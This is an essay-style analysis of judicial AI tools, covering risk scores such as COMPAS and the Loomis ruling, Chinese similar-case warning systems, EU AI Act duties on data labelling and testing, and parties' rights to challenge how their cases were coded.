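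When judges depart from a risk score, they may have good reasons. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges see risk scores when they sentence people for serious crimes. The scores affected sentences, but the economists found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame, so the judges were making a value judgement that the risk score did not cover.

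Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research, most of it American, and found that the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode the tools, and there was little evidence about when overriding them improved or worsened decisions. On these findings, a judge who moves halfway to the recommended answer every year would be unusual in the United States.

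Chinese judges may change their decisions more because disagreeing with the system has worse consequences for them, but the two countries' systems also differ in what they recommend and in which cases. A court could test this explanation by giving all its judges the same advice and randomly choosing the cases in which departures from that advice are sent to a superior.

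## Legal and ethical safeguards

If a European court bought a system like those in China that warn judges when a sentence departs from earlier ones, it would first need to know whether EU law treats the system as high-risk. Only then would the supplier have a legal duty to check the data behind the warnings. Most other official texts on judicial AI are guidance and concentrate on how judges use a system, long after someone has labelled the cases.

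### The main laws and guidelines

| Text | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Binding, but most duties for court tools start on 2 December 2027 | Data governance, documentation, testing, human oversight |
| Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems (2018) | Not binding | Fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, user control |
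| Chinese Supreme People's Court's opinions on judicial AI (2022) | Official policy for Chinese courts | AI only assists, judges stay responsible, court authorities can review the systems |
| UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals (2025) | Not binding | Explainability, auditing and human oversight, among others |

In 2023 the Council of Europe added a checklist for applying its charter, and its advisory council of judges published an opinion on technology that assists courts.

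The AI Act puts heavy duties on systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The reason given in Recital 61, part of the Act's introduction, is the risk of bias, errors and opacity. Under the same recital, humans must still make the final decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The law presumes that a supplier who follows such a standard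 meets the matching duty. A future standard on data could therefore influence how developers label cases more than the Act's general wording does.

### Which court tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how it would classify court software.

| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
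| Groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and proposes text for the new one | High-risk as a whole, even if one part alone would not be |
| Searches a database by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions it does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |
| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk |

Much of the software described so far would be high-risk on this view, including systems that retrieve similar cases by their facts. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Cuatrecasas (2026), a law firm, notes that the draft leaves out tools used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. A wrong label in a law firm's prediction tool could still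 lead someone to give up a good claim.

The deviation warnings are a harder case. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains an exemption for tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The tool must not be meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A supplier could argue that the warnings qualify because the judge has already written her draft and the head of her division will review it. But the exemption seems a poor fit for a warning meant to make her reconsider, and it only covers tools that pose no significant risk to people's rights.

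The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them. A tool that predicts reoffending from a defendant's history does this, but one that only compares the length of sentences for similar thefts might not. The supplier makes the initial decision on whether the exemption applies and must document it before selling the system.

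### Protecting data and labels

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the amended text of the AI Act's rules on data, comes closest to a law on labelling. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they annotate and label data, and must formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which makes construct validity a legal duty. The data must be representative, suited to the place where a court will use the system and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

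The duty helps only if the developer states the assumption precisely enough for someone to prove it wrong. The older Strasbourg dataset, for example, labelled thousands of inadmissible applications "non-violation". If its developers had written that the label means "the court examined the complaint and found no violation", anyone who compared a few dozen cases with that definition would have found the inadmissible applications. But if they had written "the court did not find a violation", most of the misleading labels would have passed, because that is also true of inadmissible applications.

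The duty to avoid errors does not determine which label a developer should use when lawyers disagree about whether a driver's conduct was reasonable. Their disagreement is not the kind of error a clerk makes by recording a lost case as won, so either label could satisfy the duty.

A hidden choice of scale is harder still to catch. In the phone-records example, the outcome depended on whether a serious interference scored 3 or 5. If a developer trained a model on such scores, the choice of scale would be one of the assumptions that Article 10 covers. But for systems that involve no training, Article 10 covers only the data used for testing. If someone typed Alexy's numbers into a program by hand and tested it on flawless data, Article 10 would not require anyone to examine the numbers. Such a program might not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their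 outputs and excludes those that only carry out rules written by people.

The Act's documentation duties go further, because the supplier must record its main design choices and labelling procedures. If a system counts as AI and as high-risk, these records should include the choice of 3, 4 or 5. However, the records are for the authorities, and the stove owners in Kraków, or people in a similar position, would have no general right to read them.

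Article 10 does address one problem from the Chinese courts. Developers must examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a sentencing tool learns from judges who have already seen its advice. The duty covers biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, so it should apply if this feedback lengthens sentences without good reason. It is less clear whether the duty covers a general loss of variety between judges' decisions.

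None of these texts specifies how to label an evaluative concept. A developer may ask annotators about facts or about verdicts, hire one lawyer or twenty, and keep or discard their disagreements. From December 2027, EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to manage and document such choices, without prescribing which to make.

### Proposals for better labels

Researchers have suggested several ways to fill this gap, some of them originally for datasets in general.

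| Proposal | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the exact question annotators answered | Using answers about facts to score a model's verdicts | A careless answer to a clear question |
| Record annotators' backgrounds and keep all their answers | Labels that depend on one adjudicator | A mistake that every annotator makes |
| Keep judges' votes and dissents | A nine-to-eight decision that looks unanimous | Doubts that no judge expressed |
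| Publish scales and weights, with results under other plausible numbers | A result that depends on scoring "serious" as 3 or 5 | A relevant value that nobody included |
| Leave some judgements uncoded | A false comparison between privacy and safety | A proxy that brings the same judgement back in |

Bender and Friedman proposed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) that language datasets should come with a description of the people who labelled them. For legal data, this could include where annotators trained and whether they had worked for prosecutors or defendants. But if there are only two annotators, a description such as "former lawyer at the Strasbourg court" may identify one of them, and that person might then label more cautiously. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the annotators' backgrounds as a group and letting only auditors see who gave each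 label.

Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, treat data curation, annotation and output verification as separate tasks. They point out that annotating legal reasoning takes expertise, and they ask lawyers and AI researchers to release open materials, which help people catch wrong labels. Namazov and colleagues could audit the Strasbourg datasets because the labels and most of the underlying judgments were public, whereas nobody outside the Chinese court system could run the same check on a private sentencing tool.

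Human review before publication also catches problems that automatic checks miss. *PROSE* (2026) describes a dataset of criminal cases in which a language model changed the facts so that the charge no longer held. After automatic checks, 12,564 pairs of original and altered cases remained. Two junior annotators independently reviewed each pair, and a senior expert decided the disputes. The reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs, about one in 12. The senior expert re-examined only disputed pairs, so an error that both juniors missed would have stayed in the dataset.

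Review can also remove cases that should stay in a dataset. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of AI for judicial work, excluded every item on which its reviewers could not agree. This makes sense for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a cited statute exists. A dataset on reasonableness that followed the same rule would lose the contested cases, where judges most need help, and a model's score on the remaining cases would overstate its ability.

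Keeping dissents in the data would be easy for the European Court of Human Rights, where a program can extract the votes. It is impossible for courts that publish only a single judgment without votes, but developers can at least mark those labels "unanimity unknown" so that nobody assumes the judges agreed.

### Judgements that nobody should code

A few laws already forbid certain kinds of coding. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. This protects judges from crude rankings. The same rule in Australia would also have stopped the count of how many of Judge Street's rejections higher courts had overturned. The ban covers the judge's identity, not the value judgement, so a developer may still label every decision as fair or unfair.

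The AI Act bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A tool that also uses the person's criminal record may fall outside the ban, so the ban does not generally prohibit risk scores like those from COMPAS.

A more selective approach is to code the parts of a decision that someone can check and leave the rest to the judge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal rules into a formal language so that software can verify each step. Where the rules fix the answer, the software proves that the result follows from them. Where they call for judgement, it checks only that the analysis addresses every required factor, in the right order, with valid steps between them. It would probably have caught GPT-5.4 skipping the question of whether the interference in *Tergek v Türkiye* was lawful. It would not have flagged a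 score of 3 for a serious interference, because the arithmetic is valid whatever the score.

This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on someone correctly separating checkable factors from value judgements. Two judges can disagree about when a manufacturer is responsible, so the question "Did the manufacturer's negligence cause the explosion?" can involve a value judgement even though it looks like a checkable factor. A developer who excludes the final verdict from coding may therefore still have coded the value judgement behind it at an earlier step.

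### Testing before use

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, suppliers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or a court starts using it. They must set the metrics and thresholds in advance, which stops them from choosing whichever score looks best afterwards.

The EU AI Act's testing requirement would not have stopped the Strasbourg model that relied on paragraph numbers. The model scored well until researchers deleted those numbers, so the supplier would have needed to test it without them to find the problem, and the Act lets the supplier choose the tests. Suppliers of court tools also certify their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system first.

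Courts have sometimes required more of public bodies that use such tools. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged five tests that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The service had known for years of concerns that the tests might not work for Indigenous people, but it had not established that they did. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate.

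The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned facial recognition in public places. The police had not checked whether the software made more mistakes for women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer treated the details of its training data as a trade secret, but the court did not accept that as a reason to skip the check.

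These rulings would help to expose a risk score that works worse for one group, but not a label that is equally wrong for everyone. Both rest on particular statutes, and the British equality duty does not apply to judicial functions. It would be more likely to bind a ministry that buys a system for the courts.

Testing for differences between groups also requires data that developers may be reluctant to hold. Under strict conditions, EU law allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

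### Use by the judge: *State v Loomis*

The best-known ruling on algorithmic advice came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, but he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high-risk score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its calculation was a trade secret.

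The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including these:

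- The company does not disclose how it calculates the score or weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court did not understand COMPAS well enough. The court had turned down a request from the company that developed COMPAS to file a brief, which might have helped.

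A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) objected that judges cannot tell from such warnings how much to discount the score. A judge who reads that a tool may overrate minority offenders does not know whether a defendant's score of 8 should be a 7 or a 4. The warnings also concern the tool as a whole, so they would not reveal that a clerk had entered a conviction twice. Loomis could have caught that mistake by using his right to check his own data, but he could not have caught a badly chosen weight that way.

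Later American courts have mostly continued to allow risk scores. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) cites two decisions from Iowa and one from Michigan, made in 2018 and 2019, as examples. The Iowa defendants had not raised their due process arguments at sentencing, so the state's supreme court did not decide whether those arguments were right. A right to object therefore does little for defendants who do not know in time what to object to.

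### Human oversight and what a judge can check

Under the AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, and override them. The Council of Europe's charter has a similar principle of user control, under which a judge should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result. The Chinese opinions contain equally firm rules. AI may not decide in place of a judge, its results are only for reference, and users can decline its help at any time. In practice, judges are less free to do so where a supervisor hears about each departure from the AI's results and the court appraises judges on their records.

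A judge can catch only the errors she is able to check. In *Shahid v Esaam* (2025), a court in Georgia overturned a divorce order because the trial judge had relied on cases that did not exist. Anyone with access to a law library could have discovered that. But if a system gives "risk of injury was remote" a weight of 0.6, a judge has no source to check that number against.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out what American lawyers may do when checking an AI tool's output takes a lot of work. They can decline the task, do it without the tool, check everything even if this means redoing the work, or check what they can and accept some remaining risk. They can also split the task and use the tool only for parts that they can verify and on which there is evidence of its reliability. This last option suits judges best. A judge could let a system find similar cases and list the factors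 in each, then read the cases herself and weigh the factors without a score. She would catch an invented precedent and some wrongly coded factors, but she would still miss a relevant case that the system failed to retrieve.

### Challenge by the parties

Paul Zilly first heard of his COMPAS score at his sentencing hearing. The prosecutor had agreed to a year in county jail, but Judge Babler saw the score and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Zilly's lawyer later called one of the creators of COMPAS, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given 18 months without the score. The challenge succeeded without anyone seeing the formula because it concerned the score's intended use, but it required a lawyer with the time to find the right witness.

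Lim and Akdemir report that, for both DNA software and risk scores, common law courts usually accept evidence of a tool's overall accuracy without requiring disclosure of how it works. In *State v Pickett* (2021), however, a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA program, on condition that they kept it confidential.

Lim and Akdemir think overall accuracy may be enough for DNA if an independent reviewer has also checked how the errors fall across different groups. Predictions of behaviour need more, because a defendant cannot contest a score without knowing which facts raised it and by how much. This distinction is useful, and it applies even more strongly to value judgements, because a laboratory can test DNA software on samples whose source it knows, but there is no comparable set of laws known to be disproportionate.

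The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter view of trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court handling the dispute, which then decides what she may see. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it does not directly cover a judge who reads a system's advice and decides for herself, but the same disclosure procedure could easily work for court software.

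The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems harms their rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Council of Europe's charter, which is not binding, would let parties object to AI processing of their case and have a court hear it directly.

### Seeing how one's own case was coded

An explanation of the system's role might not include the labels it assigned to the case. Suppose a Chinese similar-case system missed the voluntary surrender of the suspect who ran to the police station. If his lawyer received a list of the coded facts, she would notice at once that "surrendered voluntarily" was not on it. Disclosing the list takes the least effort of any safeguard against a wrong label in a live case, because the person with the strongest reason to find the error does the checking.

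European data protection law already gives people a right of access to their personal data, but the scope of that right is uncertain. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for residence permits asked the Dutch authorities for the legal analysis in their files. The Court of Justice held that they could see the facts about themselves but not the analysis, because it was not personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the same court held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data.

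A party should therefore have access to a descriptive label, such as "the dog is large". A normative label, such as "the tenant broke the rule", could be treated like the legal analysis in *YS* or like the examiner's comments in *Nowak*. The party has at least as much reason to see a normative label as a descriptive one, because both affect the program's output in the same way. This holds even if the court in *YS* was right that a person cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy as they can check a fact.

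Even with this access, parties can correct labels only in their own case, not in the thousands of other people's cases that trained the model. They may also find it hard to notice a factor that the developers never thought of, and people without lawyers may not know which missing label matters. Regular outside audits would have to cover the training data.

### The same words in different courts

Nearly every official text on judicial AI calls for reliability, freedom from bias and transparency. Lim and Akdemir compare how courts in the United States, Britain and Australia use these words with how Chinese courts do, and argue that the two groups largely mean different things by them.

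| Word | In common law courts | In Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The output is accurate in this case, and the other side can test it | The system gives stable and uniform results across all courts |
| Bias | A violation of someone's right to equal treatment | A threat to social harmony, or a technical flaw |
| Transparency | The parties can see the reasons and challenge them | Supervisors can see what the judge did |

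Faxin 2.0 suggests similar cases to Chinese judges. If a judge plans to award damages outside the usual range, the system records a warning and sends the case for review. The parties see the judgment but not the warning or the suggested range. A supervisor could fairly call the system very transparent even though the claimant might never learn that a range existed.

The difference also affects which labels count as wrong. Chinese authorities leave some controversial rulings out of the public database that supplies much of the training data. A developer who wants to represent what courts decided would see these as missing cases, while an official who wants the system to reflect approved interpretations would see their removal as quality control. Both could accept a guideline that calls for reliable data and still disagree about what it requires.

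Lim and Akdemir acknowledge that they mainly describe how these systems are meant to work, and that judges may comply only superficially. The contrast also seems smaller in practice than in principle. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, so in that respect he was hardly better off than a claimant whose judge uses Faxin. But he at least knew that a score existed and could argue about it in open court.

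They doubt that shared definitions or technical standards would solve the problem, and want negotiators to set out how each legal system understands a word before agreeing on a rule that uses it. A guideline on labels could make the differences visible by replacing "transparent" with specific questions: who may see the labelling question, the annotators' disagreements and the labels in a particular case, who can demand a correction, and whether the judge has to respond. Governments would probably give different answers, but a defendant could then learn from the guideline whether he has a right to see how the system coded his case.
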